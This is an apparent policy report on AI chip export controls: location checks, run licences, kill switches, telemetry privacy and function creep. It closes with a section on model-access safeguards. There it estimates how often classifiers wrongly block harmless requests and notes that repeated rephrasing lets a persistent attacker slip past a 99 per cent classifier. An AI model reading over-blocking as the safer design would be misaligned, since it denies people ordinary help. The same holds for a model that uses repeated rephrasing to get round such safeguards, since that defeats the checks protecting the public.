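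CSET recommends ping-based checks supplemented by a small number of inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) similarly suggests checking timing first and following up with a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Timing checks reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet switched on. They also don't suit data centres that deliberately stay off the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points out that such sites could use periodic audits instead, but they would then have to pay more.

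Cheap checks may also be poor ones. The CSET team assessed whether five types of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security, but the June text of the Act would still accept inventories. Companies that chose them might keep their compliance costs down while providing very little public benefit.

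### The industry's objections

Chip companies have argued that tracking costs too much and may not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two American trade groups, joined other industry bodies in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Act's "burdensome" requirements. In their letter, quoted by Transformer, they called for a full review of technical feasibility first and warned that the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, again opposed the bill as potentially unworkable.

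The feasibility objection has become harder to defend. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature by December 2025. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the claim, but Nvidia's decision in November to require the software from some customers supports it.

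Another complaint was the timetable, because the Act as introduced allowed 180 days and a major change to a chip's architecture takes two to three years. That gap matters only if tracking needs new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware for the exchange. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months, and the June 2026 text allows a year.

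Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which better engineering can't change. Lawful data centres may therefore have to pay for customer checks as well as location checks. The November rule on remote access has already had this effect on customers who must also install Nvidia's software.

### Who pays when chips are scarce

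Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so Nvidia can pass the cost of a control on to foreign buyers. If a buyer in Texas will pay $30,000 for a chip, and tracking a chip sold abroad costs Nvidia $125, the company has no financial reason to accept less than $30,125 from a buyer in Warsaw. The Warsaw buyer therefore bears the cost and passes on what it can to the companies and universities that rent its machines. If supply exceeded demand, Nvidia would want both customers and might absorb some of the $125 to keep the Warsaw sale.

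Foreign buyers can also face delays. Moran (2026) reports in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that Nvidia, along with its new tracking requirement, reaffirmed its support for giving the United States and allied nations priority access to its advanced chips. This is a change of position for Nvidia. The Gain AI Act, a 2025 bill sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Eastland reports Banks's complaint that Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. At the December hearing, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies.

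Investors seemed unworried about the tracking requirement. Shares in two cloud companies it could affect, Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius, rose about 9 per cent after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of compliance, because other news can move a share price on the same day and a large, well-documented company may gain from a rule that its smaller rivals struggle to meet.

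Nvidia's customer vetting has probably harmed some buyers far more than its location software will. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved Asian customers that left out more than half of its previous customers in the region. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese account of that report, says Nvidia's staff now visit data centres, check contracts and interview end users, with the Commerce Department taking part. Companies that fail can correct the problem and apply again.

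Such a list might exclude many lawful buyers. If 10 of 100 customers divert chips, and the vetting rejects 51 customers, including all 10 diverters, then 41 of the 51 rejected companies, or 80 per cent, have done nothing wrong. The true proportion may be lower if many of the rejected companies were shells with no data centre to supply. Some honest companies will return to the list, but until they do, they can't buy directly from the leading supplier, and their own customers have to find computing power elsewhere.

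### Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Data centres in South-East Asia face these costs together with the licences that the November rule requires. A licence can be expensive even when the government eventually grants it, because the building, the loan and the grid connection cost money while the owner waits. Take a company that plans to rent out 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. A 90-day delay postpones

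10,000 × $2 × 24 × 90 = $43.2 million

of rental income. The company doesn't lose all of this, since the chips will still earn money once they arrive. But by then they will be three months closer to obsolescence, and an impatient tenant may have signed with a competitor that didn't have to wait.

The same rule makes it harder to serve large Chinese tenants. How much a data centre loses depends on who replaces them. If the Chinese tenant would have paid $2.20 per GPU per hour and the next customer pays $2, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs loses about $17.5 million a year at full occupancy. If no one else wants the capacity, it loses the whole rent. The smaller loss is more likely while computing power remains scarce, though a company that built its halls to one tenant's specification could lose more.

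Chip controls affect Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand differently. Malaysia has attracted much of the region's recent construction, so delays there affect builders and electricity suppliers as well as cloud companies. Singapore has less land and power to spare, and its companies earn more from buying, financing and reselling equipment that runs elsewhere. Investigators associate those activities with diversion, so a lawful Singaporean reseller may face close scrutiny even if it never operates a data centre. Thailand has a smaller industry, and the White House has claimed that Moonshot used Blackwell chips there, so a Thai operator may have to work harder to satisfy its suppliers.

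Smuggling is partly responsible for the burden on lawful buyers in the same country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that on 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Each such discovery strengthens the argument for requiring licences for exports to a whole country, which would affect every Malaysian buyer. The article also cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself, so it mainly burdens honest companies.

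### Lost sales and research budgets

Opponents of export controls often argue that lost sales weaken the companies the United States wants to keep ahead. Chipmakers fund research from revenue, so a smaller market today could mean that chips in a few years are slower than they would otherwise have been, for American customers as well as foreign ones. If so, the loss to future users would be an externality.

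Chip controls put Nvidia's sales to China at risk. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, equivalent to $9.6 billion a year. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was licensed to ship there. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress is considering along with the Chip Security Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

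A refused sale reduces a chipmaker's revenue only if no other buyer wants the chip. Suppose a manufacturer can make 1 million chips and has orders for 1.3 million. A control that cancels 200,000 orders would not reduce its revenue, because it could still sell every chip it makes. If it had orders for only 1.1 million, the same control would leave 100,000 chips unsold. At $30,000 each, that is $3 billion in lost revenue, and a company that spends a tenth of its revenue on research would have $300 million less to spend on research.

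The market at present looks more like the first case. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that opposed selling the H200 to China, estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s for other buyers. Both chips use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. IFP calculated that the United States loses 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gains from each exported H200, which implies that a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 (0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7). If those figures are right, refusing the sale helps American cloud companies and costs Nvidia little.

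IFP's calculation assumes that memory makers can't increase their output at all. That may be nearly true over a few months, but less so over several years, as they build new factories. If supply catches up with demand, refused sales will start to reduce Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia may also find it hard to win back customers who left during the shortage, because a laboratory that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips would have to pay to switch again.

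### Whether controls strengthen rival suppliers

*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (Vipra, 2024) argues that controls built into chips could undermine their own purpose in the long term by encouraging a competing chip industry. If AI is valuable enough for the United States to restrict the hardware, China has reason to spend heavily on making its own. Other countries would also try to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Vipra's example is RISC-V, an open-source design for the interface between a chip and its software. India, China and the European Union have all promoted it as an alternative to buying licences from companies such as Arm.

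Vipra sees some benefit in such a separation, because parallel industries could give buyers more choice and make it harder for a few American companies to dominate AI. The separation can therefore hurt Nvidia's shareholders and reduce Washington's influence while helping a cloud company in São Paulo get competing bids. Vipra thinks the controls would do the most harm if they failed to hold back Chinese chipmaking but gave governments and companies lasting power over everyone else's hardware.

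China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 seems to support the argument. After American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Nvidia denied that they could. According to Transformer, the company resisted tracking partly because it feared that foreign customers would lose trust in its products and switch to competitors.

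The timing suggests tracking has played only a small part in China's shift to domestic chips so far. China set targets for domestic chip production in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, and Huawei released its Ascend 910 AI processor in 2019. The United States first banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that those bans, rather than any tracking scheme, pushed Chinese companies towards domestic hardware and more efficient software. Nvidia did not require location checks from any group of customers until November 2026. The threat of tracking could have influenced Chinese decisions from mid-2025, but China's policy was already ten years old by then.

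The partial reversal of the ban in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, gives a better test. If American restrictions had been the main reason for China's shift, its companies should have returned to Nvidia and its government should have eased its own chip programme. The companies did lobby for permission to buy the chips. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found no sign that the new policy was changing China's push for its own chips, and Beijing had still not approved the purchases by July. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China generally discourages purchases of American AI chips, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

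Beijing's own blocks on chip purchases reduce the lost sales that can fairly be attributed to American controls. Suppose Chinese companies want to buy $10 billion of Nvidia chips and Beijing would block 70 per cent of the purchases. An American ban then costs Nvidia $3 billion in sales, because it would have lost the other $7 billion anyway. But Beijing's policy is partly a response to earlier American bans. Allowing sales again for a few months can't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted them, because a government that has experienced one ban has good reason to prepare for another.

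Estimates of Huawei's progress differ widely. Before Washington allowed the H200 sales, IFP put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. It did not expect Huawei to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, though Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) forecasts that Chinese factories will be able to print millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, in 2026 with older machines.

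AEI estimates how many dies the machines could print, while IFP estimates actual production, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most 1 million processors, and fewer if some were defective or Huawei couldn't obtain enough memory. Even so, AEI's figure would be hard to reconcile with an output of only 1 or 2 per cent of America's unless the defects or memory shortages were severe. Both institutes want tighter controls, IFP because it thinks China is far behind and AEI because it thinks China is catching up.

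Part of Huawei's growth also came from getting round controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the company obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Those chips show that Huawei had customers, but they are poor evidence that it could have made as many in China.

Buyers outside China are unlikely to switch to Chinese chips soon, because Huawei has little to sell them. Industry sources told the Financial Times in July that China had a severe shortage of AI chips, and one technology executive said that every domestic supplier had sold out, even of low-end models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A Malaysian company that rejected a tracked Nvidia chip in 2026 would probably have had to settle for a less powerful one or wait.

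Such buyers may still worry about what comes after tracking. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require operators to hold licences for advanced processors and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. That is close to the run licence described earlier. A government planning its data centres for the 2030s has to consider whether a chip that reports its location today will need American permission to work later. If Huawei has spare chips to export by then, a buyer might accept slower hardware to avoid that risk. Tracking could therefore help rival suppliers more in countries that can still buy freely than it has in China.

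### Costs for American allies

Some of the costs fall on companies in allied countries that make chip-factory equipment. ASML has told investors that it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, the third of the bills attached to the defence package, would restrict those sales further. It gives American officials time to negotiate with allied governments, then directs them to apply the controls abroad anyway. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers have softened it to require American permission instead. AEI wants to go further in restricting the purchase and upgrading of older machines. If Congress agreed, much of the cost would fall on Dutch and Japanese companies, whose employees and shareholders mostly can't vote in American elections.

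The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have restricted allied buyers. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits, while countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Nearly all other countries faced a national ceiling on purchases. This middle group included Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, as well as Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

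The ceiling was 790 million units of total processing performance per country through 2027. At about 15,800 units for an H100, this came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

The ceiling of 50,000 H100 GPUs was half the number that one American company, xAI, had already put in a single cluster in 2024. Because the rule counted performance, the ceiling would have allowed fewer chips as they became faster. It would have covered only about 22,000 B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and approved companies could obtain separate allowances, so 50,000 was not an absolute maximum. But a Polish cloud company would have had to seek an approval that a German competitor didn't need. Some of its customers would probably have moved to Germany, so another ally would have gained part of what Poland lost.

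The rule also included an example of the exchange that supporters of tracking propose. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* explains that a company could obtain one of the separate allowances only if it could verify that its chips had stayed in the intended country. Timed location checks were one possible way to do so. A company in Poland that accepted those checks could have obtained chips above the national ceiling.

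The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect. This removed both the ceilings and the allowances that rewarded tracking. The Chip Security Act would restore the duty to verify without guaranteeing the larger allowance, and CBO expects the government to refuse more licences as a result. CBO did not estimate how many extra sales looser rules might allow, so its forecast does not rule out a net gain for buyers.

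The ceilings may have cost developers money even though they never applied. A developer in Warsaw who had to sign an electricity contract in March 2025 could not have known that the limit would be withdrawn by mid-May. Building a smaller data centre or moving the project to Germany would have been a reasonable response to the published rule. Either decision would be expensive to reverse, and developers received no compensation when the rule was withdrawn.

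## Do controls built into chips weaken security or privacy?

Buyers who would never smuggle a chip may still object to having a control inside it. Their security argument is that a control needs a privileged key or channel, which can make a chip do something its owner can't refuse. Anyone who steals that key gains the same power over every chip that accepts it. The control therefore creates an externality by exposing owners who broke no rule to a new risk.

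Nvidia's slogan for this position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American group that also opposes backdoors in encryption, opposed the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025. It argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could locate the chips in military and government systems or disable them. It also warned that old chips might keep such flaws for years.

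The Center feared disablement because of a clause in the Senate bill that required two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. It concluded that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That goes too far, because the clause only required a study, and the June 2026 text no longer has this wording. The worry would still apply to any law that did require such a switch.

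Supporters reply that the Act requires nothing of the kind. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that owners could inspect and control the software for ping-based checks, and that it could not slow a chip or read what the chip is processing. It also claims that the Act prohibits kill switches, although the Act merely does not require them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 required neither tracking technology nor remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

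Much of the dispute comes from treating different designs as if they were the same. The three steps give different results for a location check, a run licence and remote disablement.

### A location check that only answers

A location check gives nobody privileged power over the chip. The landmark server, which times the chip's replies, holds only public keys and can't send the chip commands. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security purposes.

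An attacker who copied all the data on a landmark server would get a list of public keys and a history of locations. This data could be sensitive, but nobody could use it to stop a chip. A chip's secret key is more useful to an attacker, who can extract it with physical access, skill and the right equipment, and then impersonate the chip. This mainly helps smugglers, but it could also hurt an honest owner by making their chip seem to be in two places at once. The damage is limited as long as each chip has its own key and the maker keeps no copies, because impersonating 1,000 chips would then require extracting 1,000 keys.

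The software that sends the replies is a more realistic weakness. It runs on the owner's networked servers, and any such program can have flaws. If a rule or contract makes the program compulsory, every site has the same flaw and owners can't just remove the program. Publishing the code helps because owners can inspect each new version before they install it. A rule that forced automatic updates would remove that protection.

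The maker already holds a much more dangerous key, the one it uses to sign firmware. Many chips run only firmware signed by their manufacturer, as *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains. A thief with the signing key could write firmware that disables a chip, even if no one had ever checked the chip's location. A reply-only check adds little to the existing danger.

Nvidia has drawn a similar distinction. The Action Fund quotes it as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia's new requirement weakens that user control, since a foreign neocloud that removes Fleet Intelligence may have trouble buying more chips. But this commercial pressure doesn't give an outsider a way to break into the neocloud's machines. The security objection to a location check is therefore weak, provided that the check can only report the chip's location.

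### A run licence that expires

A run licence depends on a privileged key, because every chip has to trust the issuer's signature. But the key signs permissions, so a thief would mainly use it to issue licences for smuggled chips. The thief couldn't cancel an honest owner's current licence if the chip always kept the longest valid licence it had received.

A different threat to honest owners is that renewals stop. An attacker could stop them by breaking into the issuer's servers or blocking its messages. Even without a security breach, the issuer could refuse to renew, by its own choice or on a government's orders.

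How soon a failure at the issuer stops chips from working depends on how long licences last. If licences lasted 90 days and chips renewed every 30 days, every chip would have at least 60 days left, so the issuer would have to be out of action for 60 days before the first chip stopped. If licences lasted a week and chips renewed on the last day, a one-day failure would stop about one chip in seven. The shorter licence is better against smuggling, because a diverted chip would stop within a week instead of working for up to three months, but it puts lawful owners at greater risk.

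A run licence doesn't need a permanent network connection, because someone can carry the licence to the machine as a file. This removes one route for attackers and suits data centres that stay offline. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this offline licensing and describe it as a possible future tool for cases where the risks of AI, or an untrustworthy buyer, would justify it.

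Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorisation, but they warn that firmware isn't completely resistant to physical attack. A smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time to attack it, while a lawful data centre has no reason to do so. If only firmware enforces the requirement, the most determined smugglers could therefore get around it, while every lawful owner would still depend on whoever issues the authorisation.

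### Remote disablement

All three steps of the objection hold for remote disablement. The chip must accept an order to stop from someone other than its owner. Whoever controls the signing key can send that order to every connected chip that accepts the key, and the owners have no licence period in which to react. Smugglers can keep their machines offline, so lawful owners whose customers need a connection are the most exposed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that a shutdown could put lives at risk if the chips serve hospitals or critical infrastructure without a working backup.

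Engineers could reduce this danger by requiring several signatures. Suppose a shutdown order needs three keys, and each has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing all three would be

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But if all three key holders used the same software, one flaw could expose every key, and the chance could be close to 1 per cent again. Extra signatures also give no protection against a flaw in the code with which the chip checks them.

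A delay would also make remote disablement safer. If a chip waited seven days before carrying out an order to disable itself, its owner could report a false order and the issuer could cancel it. But a smuggler would get the same seven days' warning. The safeguards that protect honest owners also make remote disablement less useful. A location check avoids this trade-off because it can't stop a chip.

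Both sides cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. The comparison fits a remote kill switch better than a location check, because a kill switch, like the Clipper chip, gives outsiders a special power that an attacker could take over.

### What location data and telemetry reveal

A control that can't affect the chip can still weaken privacy by exposing information. A location reply reveals which chip answered and roughly how far it is from a server. The Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, a more cautious figure than the 20 miles cited by Voltgrid News. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,900 square miles, nearly thirty times the area of Singapore. The exporter usually knows the data centre's address already, so it learns little from one reply.

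Many replies together can also reveal how many chips a company has in each region, when it moves them and when it switches them off. These facts are trade secrets for a commercial cloud company and could be military secrets for an army. The control's purpose doesn't require that much detail. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to (quoted in Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). A server could meet that aim by recording only whether each chip is in a permitted country and deleting the timings.

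The Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the reporting duty, but the government could learn more in two other ways. Nvidia wants its customers to use Fleet Intelligence to show their chips' locations in BIS audits, and the June text of the Act would let the Commerce Department keep a register of where every exported chip is and who is using it.

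Fleet Intelligence also does more than check locations. In a May 2026 blog post, Nvidia presented it as a way to view a company's GPUs around the world, monitor their health and verify their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Health monitoring depends on telemetry, a regular stream of measurements from the machine.

Reports differ on who receives this data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says an open-source, read-only program on each server sends the telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The TechCrunch report mentioned earlier said the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia. Nvidia's description of the tool as a managed service fits TecnoAndroid's account better. The difference matters to a neocloud's customers because Nvidia also invests in and sells to many of their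 competitors.

Power draw is probably the most revealing of the common measurements. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady level for weeks. Chips that answer users' questions tend to be busier by day than at night. Someone who saw the power records could therefore guess when a customer had started training a model, and roughly how large the run was. Suppose 10,000 H100s ran near full power for 60 days. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that:

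10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A competitor could compare this total with published figures for other models to estimate when a rival product would appear and how capable it might be. The power records wouldn't reveal the training data or the finished model.

The Action Fund accepts that power patterns could reveal training schedules, though it gives no measurement of how well. It argues that if customers tolerate such monitoring for commercial reasons, they should tolerate a much less revealing location check for national security. This is a fair comparison for a system that collects only locations, but a weaker one for Fleet Intelligence, because customers who have to prove a chip's location must also install a program built to collect the more revealing data. Customers who chose the tool to find failing chips accepted that data collection in return, but neoclouds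 that must now install it have less choice, and their tenants may have no choice at all.

### What cloud providers collect about customers

Customer checks collect more about people than chip tracking does. The November rule calls for ownership records, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may also have to ask about their customers' customers and how those customers use the computing capacity. Existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the right to that information.

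The information can then spread along the supply chain. A small company that rents from a reseller might give its ownership papers to the reseller, which passes them to the data centre, which shows them to the exporter, which keeps them for BIS. If each of the four holders had a 2 per cent chance of a data breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent. The small company has no contract with most of the organisations that hold its papers. An independent auditor's certificate that no covered company owns the tenant would reduce the number of copies, if BIS accepted it.

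Some buyers also face repeated checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company's honest customers in Malaysia had already passed screening and background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He still supported the rules if they got chips to the right people.

An older proposal, made by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, would have covered many more customers. It would have required American providers of rented computing to verify their foreign customers. Each provider, including resellers, would have needed a written customer identification programme, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). The proposal had no threshold like the November rule's, which was about 760 H100s, so a foreign customer renting one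 ordinary server for a website could have had to provide a name, address, payment details and contact information.

According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a transaction, so a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking. To be safe, a provider might have monitored customers more closely than the rule required.

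The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI rules, lists it as not yet enacted, but the entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. The proposal was based on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025. The other, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, concerns malicious cyber activity, and BIS cites it as the source of the customer identification requirement. The customer checks in the November rule come from export control law and concern large amounts of computing for companies with particular owners.

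### Designs that would reveal less

Some researchers want chips to prove that they are following a rule without exposing the customer's work. Petrie and Aarne describe one such system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its two main parts are a "guarantee processor" and a "secure enclosure". The processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors the chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules. The enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering.

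Suppose a company has promised to keep a training run below a certain number of operations. The guarantee processor counts the operations and signs a statement that the total stayed below the limit. An inspector can verify the signature without seeing the model, the data or the exact count. This resembles a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim mathematically without revealing anything else, except that the inspector has to trust the hardware. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

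Such hardware is years away from widespread use. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027 but estimated that building the system into chips would take much longer. Adding it to the leading designs might take 1 to 4 years, and replacing older chips in frontier AI development another 2.7 to 3.9 years:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the shortest, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the longest.

A manufacturer that started work on built-in controls in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Hardware added to existing machines could be ready sooner, but it might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip. Firmware controls would be faster still, but they would need the chip designer's cooperation and would be harder for auditors to verify on a proprietary chip.

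O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, list resistance to physical tampering as an unsolved problem when attackers are well resourced, possibly including states. If someone could alter the guarantee processor unnoticed, its signed statements could not be trusted. The workshop report also lists the leakage of sensitive information as an unsolved problem.

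A design that better protects privacy can also allow more control over the chip. FlexHEG's design goals include control over how a chip is used, so that a company can make binding promises about the future. To keep those promises binding, the enclosure might permanently disable the chip if it detects tampering. A false alarm would then destroy an honest owner's chip, which is why Petrie and Aarne ask for very few of them. A customer worried about spying might prefer flexHEG to Fleet Intelligence, unless they worried more about losing a working machine.

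Publishing the design wouldn't settle every doubt. Vipra points out that a country subject to American hardware controls couldn't rule out that the United States was also making chips without them, or adding secret backdoors for itself. A foreign expert could use the published design to check what a factory is supposed to make. The expert would also have to inspect chips to confirm that the factory had followed the design, and would need an independent count of the chips made.

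### Function creep

Even a narrow control can later be used for other purposes. Vipra compares chip controls with facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. She argues that a system able to monitor and stop AI training could let a government shut down computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company that competed with one it favours. Companies could also misuse the system by deciding what customers may do with hardware they have bought.

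Some proponents see this flexibility as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers can't foresee every policy use of these mechanisms and should give governments and developers a set of tools to choose from later. They also suggest that chip companies could enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia, for example, could detect customers who use cheaper gaming chips for AI training and make them buy data-centre chips instead, which would raise its income without making anyone safer.

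Fleet Intelligence has already acquired a second purpose. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. The company confirmed that the software could show which country the chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could help against smuggling, according to Infobae. Within a year it had become compulsory for foreign neoclouds, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA*. The change is modest and public and has an obvious justification, but it shows how easily a company can find a new use for software it has already installed on 100,000 chips.

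Legal limits on the use of chip data can also change. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that BIS now maintains the rule covered such rentals all along. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS can extend a rule by reinterpreting it three years later, it might also reinterpret a promise about how it will use chip data.

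Courts could limit this because, as WilmerHale explained, BIS's authority over rented computing is disputed, and a judge might decide that Congress never granted it. That limit would disappear if Congress passed the explicit authorisation that Nvidia is now asking for. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not stop BIS from trying to use its older powers to require them as a condition of an export licence.

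Technical limits are harder to reinterpret than written rules. If a chip can only respond to queries, a later government can't shut it down remotely. But new firmware could add remote shutdown, so owners would also need the right to refuse updates, and outside experts would need to be able to inspect them. Deleting location records quickly would also help, because deleted data can't be put to new uses.

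Vipra's argument is most persuasive where the new use needs only a change of policy, as when BIS asks to see data that Nvidia already collects. It doesn't show that every location check leads to a kill switch, and it is less persuasive where the new use needs different firmware, a new law and the cooperation of a company that has publicly opposed that use.

Representative Bill Foster's planned bill, which would require a licence to run advanced chips, would be such a law. The Chip Security Act could reveal where a diverted chip was but not stop it from working, Infobae notes. In May 2025, Foster already wanted chips without the proper export licence to stop booting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which judged this much harder than finding a chip's location.

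Foster's plan is still meant to stop smuggling, so it isn't strictly function creep. But it would give whoever issues the licences power over working chips, and a later government could add other conditions, such as limits on what the owner computes. The risk to lawful owners depends on details Foster hasn't published: who would issue the licences, how long they would last, whether a company could appeal before its chips stop working, and whether Congress would have to approve any new condition.

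## What do limits on model access cost ordinary users?

Chip controls mostly affect the public through the companies that rent out computing power. Limits on models affect people directly, when a classifier blocks a harmless question, a service asks for a passport, or a model suddenly becomes unavailable. A wrongly blocked request usually delays one person by a few minutes, but popular services handle so many requests that a small error rate can affect many people.

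### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Take a service that receives 1 billion requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its safeguard classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. With these invented numbers,

dangerous requests stopped = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

harmless requests stopped = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000.

Only about one blocked request in 1,000 is dangerous, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them. If that rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, the classifier would still block 990 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, but wrong blocks would fall from a million to about 100,000, and about one block in 100 would be correct. Catching every dangerous request would help much less, because it would add only ten correct blocks and remove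 no wrong ones. For half the blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly block only about one harmless request in a million.

The classifier may still be worth having. If each wrong block wastes two minutes, a million of them waste about 33,000 hours. At $30 an hour, that is $1 million, or roughly $1,000 for each dangerous request stopped. This is good value if even one of the 990 dangerous requests would have led to a serious attack, but not if nearly all the people who sent them were only curious or found the same help elsewhere.

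A 99 per cent catch rate also overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who rephrases a request 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. A provider can respond by investigating accounts that keep setting off the classifier, but some of those will belong to honest people who work on sensitive subjects.

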